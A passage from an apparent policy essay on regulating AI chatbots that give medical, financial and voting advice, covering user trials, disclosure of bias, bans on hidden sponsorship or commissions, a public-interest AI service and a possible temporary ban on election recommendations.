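For medical advice, user trials should count most, because doctors can often say which course of action was right, and the British experiment with older models showed that good answers may not lead to good decisions. Regulators could allow a bias towards caution if it helps patients and the developer discloses it, but they should forbid hidden sponsorship by drug companies. If the choice depends on how a patient weighs side effects against a longer life, the system should explain the options without steering the patient towards one.

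Financial advice needs stricter limits on commercial bias, because the advisor can profit from the user's mistake. A ban on hidden commissions would regulate advisors' conduct, and a duty like Britain's would make firms look for groups of users who do badly. Governments can also improve the alternatives, for example through the public-interest AI service that Mills recommends to help people manage their money. If it worked well, commercial chatbots would have to outperform it to be worth using, just as Oregon's brokers had a better alternative to beat once target-date funds were available.

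Evaluations of voting advice have to rely mainly on testing chatbots' answers. Testers should compare several chatbots, since a lean shared across them could affect an election even if each voter barely notices it. User trials can still show whether voters learn accurate information. Paid or hidden favoritism should not be allowed.

A temporary ban on recommendations is easier to defend if an election is close, the chatbots lean the same way and voters have other ways to compare the parties. It is harder to defend if a chatbot accurately matches voters to parties and many of them would otherwise vote for a familiar name. But people who believe AI should have no part in choosing a government would support the ban in either case.
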